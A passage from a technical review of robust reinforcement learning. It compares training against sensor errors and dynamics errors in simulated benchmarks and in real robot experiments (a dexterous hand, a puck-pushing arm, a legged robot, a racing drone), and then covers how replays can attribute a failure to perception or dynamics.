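The heavier body therefore moves exactly as the original would with an extra downward force of δm(a + g). Hopper's torso has a mass of 3.53 kg, so making it 20% heavier is equivalent to adding a force of about 6.9 newtons when it is not accelerating. In the Hopper task, however, the adversary pushes on the foot, not the torso, so it cannot reproduce a heavier torso exactly.

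The experimenters trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 without an adversary, then varied the torso's mass and the friction. RARL policies earned more for most combinations. They also earned more on HalfCheetah and Walker2d when nothing had changed. The best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, against 5,093 for the best policy trained without an adversary, and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d. Some of the advantage on those two robots may therefore come from better training. Hopper is more convincing because the nominal scores were about equal (3,590 and 3,614) and RARL policies still did better with changed mass and friction.

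Five years later, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) compared RARL with several other methods. The main task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. PPO and SAC are standard training algorithms, and RAP is a variant of RARL with a population of adversaries. In these experiments, RARL's adversary tapped the pole, while RAP's adversaries disturbed the agent's actions. The table gives the error in keeping the cart and pole in place, so lower is better. Of the four adversary strengths tested, the table shows 0.5 for RARL and 1.0 for RAP.

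| Test condition | PPO, no adversary | RARL, taps on the pole | RAP, disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing changed | 0.22 | 2.98 | 0.23 |
| strong action noise | 0.26 | 2.28 | 0.27 |
| random taps on the pole | 20.1 | 8.1 | 19.5 |
| pole length and both masses × 1.5 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 17.4 |

Training against taps helped RARL handle a longer, heavier pole, but with nothing changed, its error was about 14 times that of PPO. The gain also depended on the adversary's strength. At a strength of 0.1, RARL did slightly worse than PPO on both the taps and the changed pole.

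Training against disturbed actions did not improve robustness to observation errors or dynamics errors. One likely reason is that pushing the cart cannot reproduce the effect of a longer pole. Another is that action noise hardly affected PPO to begin with, so the agent may have had little to learn from RAP's adversaries.

*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) proposed GRAD, in which the agent and the adversary each train against a growing collection of the other's past policies. The adversary can alter observations, actions or both. In one test, the researchers changed physical parameters of the robot that the adversary had never altered, and compared GRAD with two versions of RNAC, a method designed for changed dynamics.

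With a changed stiffness in Walker2d's foot joint, GRAD scored 4,204 and the two versions of RNAC scored 4,129 and 4,078. With a changed range for HalfCheetah's back actuator, GRAD scored 1,369 and the RNAC versions scored 1,143 and 768. GRAD also led on HalfCheetah before the change, with 6,047 against 5,569 for the better RNAC version. GRAD kept 23% of its score and the better RNAC version kept 21%, so their relative losses were similar.

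An agent trained against an adversary performed about as well as one trained with a method designed to handle changed dynamics. But Liang and colleagues do not state whether the adversary attacked observations, actions or both, and they give no score for an undefended agent. The test is therefore not evidence that training on false observations helps with changed dynamics.

They also replaced up to 20% of the agent's actions at random, which they liken to a change in the robot's mass or a sudden push. GRAD, trained against an action adversary, did better than the action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues, which shows transfer from one action error to another. A random action can only do what the robot's motors can do, so it is only loosely comparable to a change in mass.

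### Randomised physics and noisy sensors

The clearest sign that training against dynamics errors helps with observation errors is in the supplement to Glossop and colleagues' paper. They trained PPO on cart-poles whose pole length, pole mass and cart mass varied at random, then tested it on other kinds of error. In the widest range, the pole was 0.1 to 3 units long, compared with the usual 0.5.

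| Test condition | Error after training with fixed physics | Error after training with the widest range |
|---|---|---|
| nothing changed | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| pole length and both masses × 1.5 | 17.3 | 0.18 |
| random taps on the pole | 20.6 | 1.5 |
| noise in observations and actions | 2.5 | 0.35 |

Training with randomised physics cut the error in the last row by 86%, even though no agent had trained with sensor noise. Narrower ranges of randomisation also helped, with errors of 0.50 and 0.63. However, the test combined sensor noise with action noise, so it does not show the effect of sensor noise alone. The errors of agents trained with fixed physics also had a spread of about 6 around their average of 2.5, so a few complete failures may account for most of their error.

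Glossop and colleagues suggest that a wide range of physics also regularises training. Linear control offers a more specific reason to expect some transfer. The car steers back by a fraction k of its reported offset. If its steering could be up to three times as strong as expected, k must be below 2/3 for the car to remain stable. Lowering k from 1 to 2/3 also halves the variance that sensor noise adds to the car's position. Preparing for an unknown steering strength therefore also protects against sensor noise, but preparing for gusts does not, because gusts call for k = 1. Transfer may therefore depend on which dynamics error the designer trains on.

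The benefit disappeared on a harder task, in which Glossop and colleagues had a simulated quadrotor follow a circular path. The agent with randomised physics never learned to follow the path accurately, even in training. RARL and RAP beat PPO only on the kind of disturbance that each had trained with.

WCPG, another method in the supplement, trains on no particular error. It maximises the average of the worst outcomes, the CVaR objective described earlier. When it averaged the worst tenth, its cart-pole error was 0.65 under noise in observations and actions, compared with 2.1 for PPO, and 5.7 with the changed pole, compared with 17.7 for PPO. But it did about as well when it averaged all outcomes, with errors of 0.32 and 6.9, so the focus on the worst outcomes cannot explain the improvement over PPO. WCPG builds on SAC rather than PPO, which may explain the improvement.

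Newer methods still tend to take one kind of error at a time. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, assume that the true transition kernel P lies within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the nominal kernel P₀. They then use the identity

min over P of E_P[V] = max over η of { −(1/η) log E_P₀[exp(−ηV)] − ε/η },

which replaces a search over kernels with a search over one number, η. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and ε = 0.1. The worst allowed kernel raises the probability of the bad state to 0.72, and the expected value falls from 5 to 2.8. The right-hand side gives the same 2.8 at η = 0.094.

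In Kim and Sreenath's method, a small network predicts η, which avoids searching for it at every step. Many robot simulators are deterministic, and no other kernel lies within a finite divergence of a deterministic one. The method therefore draws possible next states from several simulators with different physical parameters, and gives more weight to the simulators where the current policy does badly. Kim and Sreenath report better results than earlier robust methods when the dynamics lie outside the training range. They call methods that defend against false inputs "orthogonal" to dynamics uncertainty, but the cart-pole results suggest that the two are sometimes related.

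### Protection that stops short of the next sensor error

Training against one error often fails to help with other errors of the same kind, so it would be surprising if it reliably helped with errors of a different kind. Sometimes it doesn't even help against the error used in training. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP with different levels of random noise and tested each agent at every level. Agents trained without noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. Training with any amount of observation noise reduced the return to nearly zero. Training with heavy dynamics noise helped a little, but only when the test noise was also heavy.

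They trained PPO for up to two million steps with noise in the dynamics to check whether the agents needed more time, but the results got worse. They tentatively suggest that the agent fails to learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and the noise at the same time.

The cart-pole result may be specific to its set-up. When Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations or actions of PPO agents on HalfCheetah, the agents' performance dropped more if they had not trained with that noise. Still, the cart-pole result shows that if an agent trained on sensor noise does badly in a changed environment, it may not have learned to handle sensor noise either. An experiment on transfer therefore has to show first that training against an error helps with that same error.

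Protection can also be specific to the size of the error. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) trained HalfCheetah agents against false observations of one fixed size. Each agent became robust to errors of about that size, but not to much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size at random during training gave broader protection.

Their method did even better by adjusting the size of the attack to the situation. It aims for attacks that still let the agent recover a share α of the gap between the worst return under the allowed attacks and the return without any attack. If those returns are 20 and 100 and α is 0.6, a policy adapted to the attack should still be able to earn 68. The attack is therefore weak on a narrow bridge, where one wrong step is fatal, and strong in the open. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well. The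 experiments used three seeds and tested only false observations, although the method also has a version for changed dynamics.

Most observation adversaries can push a reading left at one step and right at the next. Liang and colleagues required each shift to stay close to the previous one, and this restricted attack harmed WocaR-PPO, a leading defence, more than the unrestricted one did. Since a restriction cannot make the best possible attack stronger, the unrestricted attacker must have missed the worst case, and earlier tests with such attackers probably overstated how robust the agents were.

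The sharpest claim of this kind concerns Atari games. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, took agents trained to resist tiny worst-case changes to each pixel and gave them ordinary image changes, such as a brighter picture or a slight rotation. One of the two defences was SA-DDQN, from the original SA-MDP paper, and the other was RADIAL. Korkmaz measured the damage as

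impact = (score without the change − score with it) / (score without the change − lowest possible score),

so 0 means no harm and 1 means total collapse. When brightness rose by between 3.1 and 20 units, the defended agents collapsed almost completely while ordinary agents barely noticed.

Korkmaz's explanation is that worst-case pixel changes mostly add fine detail to the image, so training against them makes an agent tolerant of errors in fine detail but more vulnerable to broad ones, such as a change in brightness. Blurring tests this idea because it removes fine detail. In the game BankHeist, blurring had an impact of 0.98 on the ordinary agent and 0.003 on SA-DDQN. Blurring also affected SA-DDQN less in Pong, with an impact of 0.81 against 1.0 for the ordinary agent.

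Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives more robust agents, but the blur results show that this depends on the type of change. Most of the other changes tested at a single fixed strength were too severe to rank the agents, because their impact was close to 1 for every one. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees was enough to ruin all three agents.

A uniformly brighter image is a fixed sensor error, while the adversary in training chose new changes for every frame. Neither affects the dynamics. If training against that adversary doesn't protect against a brighter image, there is little reason to expect it to protect against a heavier robot, which does change the dynamics.

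### A metre of sensor error and a newton of force

Glossop and colleagues conclude that agents tolerate disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics. In their cart-pole results for agents trained without disturbances, however, this ranking depends heavily on the shape of the disturbance.

| Disturbance | In observations | In actions | Taps on the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | small loss | small loss | steady loss as the noise grows |
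| a lasting step | sudden failure past some size | PPO almost unaffected up to 5 newtons, then failure | large loss |
| an impulse lasting two time steps | little effect even when very large | sudden failure | sudden failure |
| a repeating sawtooth or triangle wave | return soon near zero | PPO holds up best | low return for all methods |

An impulse seems to do the least harm when it is added to the observations, but a repeating wave added there seems dangerous. This is probably because a false reading acts only through the policy. However wrong the reading is, an impulse lasting two time steps can cause at most two wrong pushes, each limited by the strength of the cart's motor. A repeating wave keeps causing wrong pushes, so the pole never gets a chance to recover.

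The sizes of the two disturbances are not comparable either. The action disturbance is a force in newtons, while the observation disturbance has four components, in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. Newtons can't be converted to radians, so an experimenter can make the agent look more sensitive to either error by choosing a wider range for it. Even two components of the same observation may not be comparable, as Chen and colleagues found with Hopper.

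Observation and state attacks of the same size, measured in the same units, can do different amounts of harm. In the highway experiment, both versions of each attack changed the same numbers by the same ε, but changing the actual state hurt an undefended driver more than changing the observation. A change to a vehicle's position persists after the attack stops, whereas a false observation does not.

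A better rule is to match errors by how much they harm an agent without special training. Experimenters would first train several such agents, then increase each kind of error separately until the agents lost, say, half their return, using a measure like Korkmaz's impact. They would keep those error sizes fixed for the rest of the experiment. A loss of half leaves room for performance to improve or worsen, unlike tests where every agent collapses.

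The linear car shows why the two errors should be matched by their effect on the ordinary car. The ordinary car corrects its full reported offset (k = 1), so sensor noise and gusts, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, both give it a typical offset of 0.2 m. Tuning the car for a noisy sensor lowers k to 0.27. Its typical offset then falls to 0.08 m under sensor noise but rises to 0.29 m under gusts. If the experimenters had instead tested gusts with a standard deviation of 0.02 m, the offset would have risen from 0.02 m to only 0.029 m, and they might have reported that protection against sensor noise barely affects performance under gusts.

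Two errors that do equal harm can differ in how much of that harm training can undo. Suppose a sensor that exaggerates every offset and a violent crosswind each halve the ordinary car's return. A policy designed for that sensor can correct for it completely, but no policy can hold the lane if the wind is stronger than the steering. The experiment therefore also needs a specialist, an agent trained on the same error used in the test. If the ordinary agent earns 50 in the wind, the specialist 60 and an agent trained on sensor errors 58, then sensor training has recovered 8 of the 10 points that training could recover. The agents that Schott and colleagues trained in dense traffic serve as specialists, which makes that experiment much easier to interpret than the others.

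Matching by harm also has a weakness, because the same error can harm some ordinary agents more than others. The aircraft policies of Venkataraman and Seiler had almost the same cost but tolerated very different amounts of error in actuator gain. An error size matched on one of them would be wrong for another, so the sizes should be set using an average over many training runs.

Engineers also can't tell from a matched pair which error deserves more attention. The sensor error that halves the return might occur every time the sun is low, while the matching gust might occur once in ten years. To compare their importance, experimenters need error sizes measured on real machines.

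## Real-robot experiments that remove one source of error at a time

Every trial on a real robot involves both sensor errors and dynamics errors, and experimenters cannot eliminate either completely. Instead, they vary the errors used in training. They train several policies in simulation, each with a different kind of error left out, and run them all on the same robot. If a policy trained without sensor noise fails where an otherwise identical policy trained with it succeeds, that robot needed a policy prepared for sensor noise.

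Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the mismatch between simulator and robot as two separate quantities:

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(·|s,a) ‖ T_real(·|s,a) ) ],

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(·|s) ‖ O_real(·|s) ) ].

T is the transition kernel, O gives the probability of each observation in state s, and D is any measure of the difference between two distributions. The averages run over the situations that arise on the real robot. Neither number measures how much return the robot loses, which Aljalbout and colleagues call the performance gap. A policy that ignores a badly simulated sensor can have a large G_perc and no performance gap. They also describe an actuation gap between the motion a policy commands and the motion the motors deliver. They warn that you cannot tell from a success rate where or why a transfer to the real robot failed, which is a reason to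 run experiments that remove one preparation at a time.

### Domain randomisation, step by step

Most of these experiments use domain randomisation, which means training in a simulator whose properties are redrawn at random. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used it to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table.

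1. They chose 95 parameters and a range for each. The mass of each part of the arm could be between a quarter and four times its usual value, and the puck's friction coefficient could be between 0.1 and 5.
2. At the start of every four-second episode, the simulator drew new values. It kept the masses and friction coefficients fixed until the episode ended.
3. One policy trained on all the episodes, about a million of them, without being told the values.
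4. The team ran that policy on the real arm without further training.

The simulator drew masses on a logarithmic scale, so half the draws were below the usual value. If it had drawn them uniformly between a quarter and four times that value, only a fifth would have been below it.

The 95 parameters also covered sensor noise and delay, although the title mentions only dynamics. The simulator added random noise to every observed number and extended the usual 40 milliseconds between actions by a random wait averaging between 1 and 8 milliseconds. Later projects randomised images as well. *DextrAH-RGB* (2024) trains a camera-guided hand to grasp objects while varying friction, joint stiffness, measurement noise and the look of the scene. It starts with fixed physics and no measurement noise, then widens the ranges during training. Domain randomisation can therefore prepare a policy for observation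 errors, dynamics errors or both.

How often the simulator redraws a value also matters. In *DexMimicAnything* (2026), a recent method for teaching robot hands from human demonstrations, each simulated environment keeps the same physical parameters, while the sensor noise and which tracking markers are hidden change at every control step. A policy with memory can learn only the values that stay fixed. To model a camera mounted slightly off centre, the simulator needs to keep the error fixed for the whole episode.

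Training maximises an average over the chosen ranges, so it gives no worst-case guarantee. A policy that scores 100 at nine of ten equally likely friction values and 0 at the tenth has a higher average (90) than one that scores 85 at all ten.

Bad combinations of many parameters may never come up in training. If a bad combination requires ten independent parameters to each fall in the worst tenth of their draws, its probability is one in ten billion, so it would almost certainly not occur in a million episodes. The real robot may also differ from the simulator in ways that no parameter describes. For example, a real finger may bend when the simulator assumes rigid parts.

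### Turning a block in a robot hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) contains one of the clearest hardware comparisons. The policy controlled a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. The score was the number of targets reached.

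They trained one policy with every randomisation and others without sensor noise, varied physics, or a group of "unmodeled effects". They tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand. In the main comparison, a motion-capture system tracked markers on the fingertips and the block, and the team alternated between policies in case the hand changed during the day. In another comparison, an image network estimated the block's position and orientation from three ordinary cameras.

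The last column of the table, calculated from the individual scores, gives the probability that a randomly chosen trial of the fully prepared policy beats a randomly chosen trial of the other policy, with ties counted as half. Equally good policies would give 50%.

| Left out of training | Block tracked by | Median score | Mean score | Fully prepared policy does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | motion capture | 13 | 18.8 | |
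| sensor noise | motion capture | 8.5 | 15.1 | 54% |
| varied physics | motion capture | 2 | 3.5 | 82% |
| unmodelled effects | motion capture | 2 | 3.5 | 85% |
| all of these | motion capture | 0 | 1.1 | 94% |
| nothing | cameras | 11.5 | 15.2 | |
| sensor noise | cameras | 3.5 | 5.9 | 74% |

If two policies were equally good, ten trials of each would produce a figure of at least 77% or at most 23% in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The losses from leaving out varied physics or unmodelled effects are therefore hard to explain by chance. With motion capture, leaving out sensor noise made no detectable difference, even though the median fell from 13 to 8.5. With cameras, the evidence that sensor noise mattered falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold.

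The camera result is still plausible, because the cameras were much less accurate than motion capture. The network's estimates from real images were off by 9.3 mm and 5 degrees on average, while the motion-capture system has a rated accuracy of about 0.02 mm. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the same explanation for why noise in training seemed to matter more with cameras.

The "unmodeled effects" group mixes dynamics errors with an observation error. It includes play in the motors, delayed and noisy actions, and small random forces on the block, but also markers that the tracking system temporarily loses. Removing the whole group does not show which of these effects the hand's training needed to include.

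The choice of sensors also made dynamics look more important. The hand has built-in touch and joint sensors, but the team withheld their readings from the policy because the noise would have been hard to simulate. This was sensible, but it removed much of the perception problem from the comparison.

Each row also comes from a single trained policy. The ten trials show how much that policy's score varies on the hand, but not how much scores would vary between policies trained in the same way. The variation between policies could be large, as it was for Venkataraman and Seiler's aircraft controllers.

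Training the policy to handle varied physics took much longer. It needed about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of real time) to learn the task without randomisation, and about 100 years (50 hours of real time) to perform equally well with all the randomisations. In later work on a hand that solves a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI let the ranges widen automatically during training. On the earlier block task, this did worse than hand-picked ranges at first, but eventually doubled the number of successes on the real robot.

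### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the arm that pushes a puck. They report success rates and numbers of trials, which give the counts below. The last column gives exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Left out of training | Successes on the real arm | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 25 of 28 | 89% | 72–98% |
| varied arm masses | 14 of 22 | 64% | 41–83% |
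| varied puck friction | 13 of 27 | 48% | 29–68% |
| varied time between actions | 5 of 17 | 29% | 10–56% |
| sensor noise | 3 of 12 | 25% | 5–57% |

Here, leaving out either sensor noise or the varied delay was enough to make the arm fail most of the time. The order of the rows doesn't show that sensor noise mattered more than friction, because the policy without sensor noise had only 12 trials and its interval covers most of the interval for friction.

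A small number of trials can reveal a large effect but can't rank effects of similar size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 60 trials of each policy. Detecting a fall from 90% to 25% takes only around ten. Peng and colleagues therefore had enough trials to show that both sensor noise and delay mattered, but too few to say which mattered more.

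The importance of sensor noise is surprising, because the puck's position came from the same make of motion-capture system that tracked the block in the robot hand. The noise may have mattered because the arm's policy also received velocities, whereas the hand's policy received only positions and orientations. Robots often calculate velocity from two successive positions, which magnifies small errors. If each position can be off by up to 1 mm and the readings are 0.04 seconds apart, the velocity can be off by up to 50 mm per second. A policy that learned from perfect simulated velocities could rely on them too heavily.

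The fully prepared policy also coped with a change to the real dynamics. Its success rate stayed about the same, at 91%, when the team attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which lowered the puck's friction and changed how it touched the table. A policy with neither memory nor randomisation failed all ten trials on the unmodified puck. Adding randomisation without memory raised the success rate to 67% over 12 trials.

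### A walking robot and its motors

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) isolated the part of the dynamics between a command and the force at a joint. The robot, ANYmal, has four legs and weighs about 32 kg. Each of its joints contains a motor, gears, a spring and several layers of control software, all of which delay or distort the commands.

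They trained policies with three models of these actuators and kept the rest of the training procedure the same:

- The ideal model assumes that a joint delivers any requested force immediately.
- The analytical model combines the joint's real control software with physical parameters from measurements and design files. The team adjusted it for more than a week.
- The learned model is a small neural network that predicts the turning force at a joint from its recent position errors and speeds. The team needed less than four minutes of recorded movement to train it.

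On the real robot, the policies trained with the ideal and analytical models both fell before completing one step. The policy trained with the learned model walked for five minutes without failing. In a separate demonstration, it kept following commands while people pushed the robot.

On movements produced by the trained walking policies, the learned network's torque predictions were wrong by 0.97 newton-metres on average, while the ideal model's were wrong by 5.74. The robot's joints used an average of 8.2 newton-metres in a walking test, so the ideal model's average error was about 70% of the torque used in walking.

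The two failed policies had trained with randomised masses and noisy velocity readings, but this did not make up for a poor actuator model. The successful policy kept working for more than three months, while the robot gained about 2 kg of equipment and a drive with a spring three times as stiff. The same training had failed completely with a different actuator model, so the policy's tolerance of added weight does not show that it was robust to dynamics errors in general.

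Hwangbo and colleagues saw the failed policies shake the robot's legs violently and think unmodelled delays were the likely cause. The simplified car from the earlier sections shows how a delay can do this. Suppose it corrects its full offset, but each correction uses the offset from one step earlier:

x′ = x − x_previous.

If the car is at the centre at one step and 0.3 m to the right at the next, its offsets from then on are 0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3, −0.3 and 0 m, repeating. It weaves across the lane forever, even without noise or wind. The weaving dies out if the car corrects only 27% of the delayed offset.

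The equation is the same whether the sensor reading arrives late or the steering responds late. A hardware experiment that varies the total delay can therefore show that timing matters, but not whether the delay came from sensing or action. This applies to the puck-pushing experiment, where the varied waiting time represented the delays of the real arm's controller.

ANYmal's policy received joint positions, estimated velocities and the robot's orientation, but no camera images. It estimated the robot's height by assuming flat ground. The experiment shows that an actuator error was enough to make this robot fall, but not whether a camera-guided walker would have more trouble with sensing.

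### Separate error models for a racing drone

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) separately measured the perception and dynamics errors of a single drone, Swift. Swift estimates its position from a camera and motion sensors, and a trained policy then chooses its thrust and rates of rotation. At racing speed, the images blur and the position estimate drifts.

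To measure both errors, they flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system gave the policy an accurate position and recorded the drone's path. They calculated the perception error as the difference between the recorded path and the drone's own estimates, and the dynamics error as the difference between the drone's actual acceleration and the simulator's prediction.

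The perception errors varied randomly from flight to flight, so the team fitted a model to generate plausible sequences of drift. The dynamics errors were largely repeatable, so for each new situation the simulator added the average error recorded in the five most similar situations. Swift then trained further with both corrections, without randomising physical parameters.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate and two from flying too slowly. These races show that the complete system works on hardware, but they don't show which of its corrections it needed.

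Kaufmann and colleagues studied that question in simulation by combining two levels of perception error with two levels of dynamics error. They compared Swift with a policy trained on simple physics and perfect observations, a version of that policy trained with randomised observations and dynamics, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path.

| | Perfect state estimates | Estimates with errors measured on the real drone |
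|---|---|---|
| Simple physics | all four methods finish | only Swift finishes |
| More accurate aerodynamics | only Swift finishes | only Swift finishes |

Either error alone kept the other three methods from completing even one lap. This is close to the full comparison that most simulator studies omit, although Swift had the advantage of training on flight data that the others lacked. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave the other methods the same model of the perception errors and kept the physics simple, they completed more of the track, but only Swift finished reliably.

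The failure of the randomised policy shows that training on both kinds of error is not enough if the simulated errors differ too much from the real ones. Sensor drift that builds up over a turn, for example, is very different from independent noise in each reading. Error models fitted to one track have limits too. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift's perception can fail if the lighting or the track's appearance changes.

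In the data-collection flights, a policy trained only in simulation could fly the real drone around the track when motion capture supplied its position. This is limited hardware evidence that the remaining dynamics error alone was not enough to make the policy fail. It doesn't contradict the simulated comparison, because the simulator used to train that first policy already included a detailed aerodynamic model fitted to real flights.

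### Camera images and robot arms

Recent robot arms often use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Experimenters can corrupt the images these models receive while leaving the arm, the objects and the policy unchanged.

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, using an arm that placed a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster. They either added motion blur to the images or dimmed the real lights and added noise. The success rate fell from 100% to at most 10%. A network that repaired the images before the policy received them raised it to between 75% and 95%. Each combination of task and condition had 20 trials.

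Twenty trials are enough to detect a difference this large, because 2 successes in 20 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 32%, while 15 in 20 suggest a rate of at least 51%. The repair changed only the images, so if it restored most of the lost successes, the corrupted images must have caused most of the failures.

The experiment does not show that vision is a bigger problem than dynamics for robot arms in general. Fang and colleagues had adjusted the policy using demonstrations from the same real environment, so it faced little physical mismatch, and they did not test a heavier cube or a weaker motor. They also chose how severe to make the blur and darkness. A fair comparison of the two kinds of error would need physical changes that do as much harm as the visual ones.

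SIMPLER (2024), a set of simulated scenes for evaluating policies trained on real robots, treats mismatched control and mismatched images as separate problems. It tunes the simulated arm to reproduce recorded movements and makes the simulated images resemble photographs of the real scene. It can apply either correction without the other.

LIBERO-Plus (2025) makes controlled changes to the camera angle, lighting, sensor noise, robot's starting pose and other features of a popular set of simulated manipulation tasks. Modest changes cut some models' success rates from 95% to below 30%, with camera angle and starting pose among the most damaging factors. A moved camera is an observation error, but an unusual starting pose is neither an observation error nor a dynamics error. The robot may see its pose correctly and move exactly as predicted, yet fail because it never learned what to do from there.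 A low score therefore does not always indicate poor perception.

Noise in the actions needs a separate test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, study both errors in vision-language-action models that continue to learn by reinforcement. They bound the lost return by a constant times

e + Σδᵢ + λε + σ√d.

Here e is the model's initial distance from an expert policy and δᵢ is how much the policy changes at training update i. The sensor error has size ε, and λ limits how sharply the actions respond to it. The motor noise has standard deviation σ in each of d action dimensions.

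Zhang and colleagues penalise sensitivity during training. This reduces λε but, as in linear control, does not reduce the motor-noise term σ√d. They also penalise large policy updates, which reduces Σδᵢ. The formula's constant can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step can magnify an earlier error by 10%, the error can grow more than 100-fold over 50 steps, so the formula is more useful for designing the penalties than for predicting a success rate.

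### How the answer depends on the task

| Task | Main source of observations | What was enough to cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| walking | joint and motion sensors | a poor actuator model |
| turning a block | motion capture | no varied physics, or no unmodelled effects |
| turning a block | cameras | probably no sensor noise in training |
| pushing a puck | motion capture and joint sensors | no sensor noise, or no varied delay |
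| drone racing, in simulation | camera and motion sensors | either realistic perception errors or realistic aerodynamics |
| placing a cube or cup | cameras | corrupted images |

Dynamics errors were the main problem for the walker and for the hand with motion capture, where the engineers had already avoided most of the perception problem. Observation errors mattered most for the arm with corrupted images, where demonstrations on the real arm had already accounted for most of the real dynamics. These results depend on both the task and which difficulty the engineers solved first.

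Which error matters more can also depend on the sensor and the robot's speed. Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth measurements usually differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do, because realistic colour images are hard to simulate. They also note that moving more slowly makes a robot less sensitive to modelling errors, actuator delays and perception noise. Observation errors are therefore likely to matter more for a slow arm with a colour camera, and dynamics errors for a fast walker with joint sensors.

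The robot-hand experiments came closest to a complete hardware comparison, but they lacked a camera-guided policy trained with sensor noise and without varied physics. Testing that policy, and one trained with neither, would show whether the two losses in performance add up or whether one failure hides the other. At 60 trials per policy, the four policies would need 240 trials. Andrychowicz and colleagues struggled to finish a much smaller set because the hand kept breaking and repairs often changed how it behaved.

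## How to tell whether perception or dynamics caused a failure

Hardware experiments show what a policy needs over many trials, but an engineer investigating a single crash needs to know what caused that crash. If a simulator can reproduce the episode, the engineer can correct one error at a time and see whether the failure disappears. The full test takes four replays:

1. Change nothing, to confirm that the simulator reproduces the failure.
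2. Replace the perceived state with the true one.
3. Restore the perceived state, and put the true dynamics into the model that the planner uses to predict the effects of its actions.
4. Make both corrections.

The world is the same in every replay. An icy bend is still icy in the third, but the planner now accounts for the ice and can slow the vehicle down. If the vehicle still crashes in the fourth, either the planner chose badly despite good information or nothing could have prevented the crash.

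### A crash with two causes

Suppose a vehicle plans to pass a wall with 1.0 m to spare, but it is 0.7 m closer to the wall than its localisation system reports. It then skids 0.6 m towards the wall, which its model did not predict. Assume the planner fully compensates for any error it knows about. The table shows how far the vehicle ends up from its planned path.

| | Model without the skid | Model with the skid |
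|---|---|---|
| Perceived position | 1.3 m, crash | 0.7 m, safe |
| True position | 0.6 m, safe | 0 m, safe |

Correcting either error alone would prevent the crash, so both are causes, and there is no unique way to say how much of the crash is due to perception. Dividing the 1.3 m in proportion to the two errors assigns 54% to perception, but this ignores the margin. If the margin were only 0.65 m, perception's share would still be 54%, even though correcting the skid would no longer prevent the crash.

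The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, takes the margin into account. It averages what each correction adds over every order in which the engineer could make them. Here, whichever correction comes first prevents the crash and the other adds nothing, so each error gets half the blame. Changing the errors while keeping the 1.0 m margin gives:

| Localisation error | Skid | What prevents the crash | Shapley split |
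|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0.6 m | either correction | 50 : 50 |
| 1.2 m | 0.6 m | correcting the localisation | 100 : 0 |
| 1.2 m | 1.1 m | only both corrections together | 50 : 50 |

The four outcomes are more useful than the split, because the first and last rows have the same split but need different repairs. In the first row, engineers can fix whichever error is easier, while in the last they must fix both.

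Another common rule is to attribute the whole failure to whichever error came first. Under this rule, the cause is perception if the localisation error came before the skid, and dynamics if the skid came first and upset the localisation.

Small differences in how a cause is worded can change which error is blamed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), on teams of language-model agents, defines a decisive error as one whose correction turns failure into success, and attributes the failure to the earliest such error. In the original example, that is the localisation error if it came first. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which robots carry out laboratory experiments, attributes the failure to the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. That is the skid, because the vehicle could have passed the wall with the localisation error alone. When there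 are two causes, *EmbodiedLab* selects the earlier one that is enough to cause failure by itself, but neither error is enough in this example. In the last row of the table, either error is enough, so correcting only one would not prevent the failure and neither is decisive under the first definition.

### Keeping the replays comparable

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) searches for the smallest change to the surroundings or the software settings that prevents a simulated accident. It requires the vehicle's path to stay nearly the same until shortly before the accident. Without this requirement, a change could count as a repair just because it kept the vehicle parked or sent it on a route that avoided the dangerous spot.

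The other traffic also has to react, because a replay with fixed traffic could make a successful correction look like a failure. *AETHER* (2026) is a driving simulator built from recorded scenes. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, 195 of 656 episodes ended in a collision that was not the tested planner's fault. In most of these collisions, a vehicle ran into the back of a car that had left its recorded path. With reactive traffic, the number of episodes ending in a collision that was not the planner's fault fell to 9.

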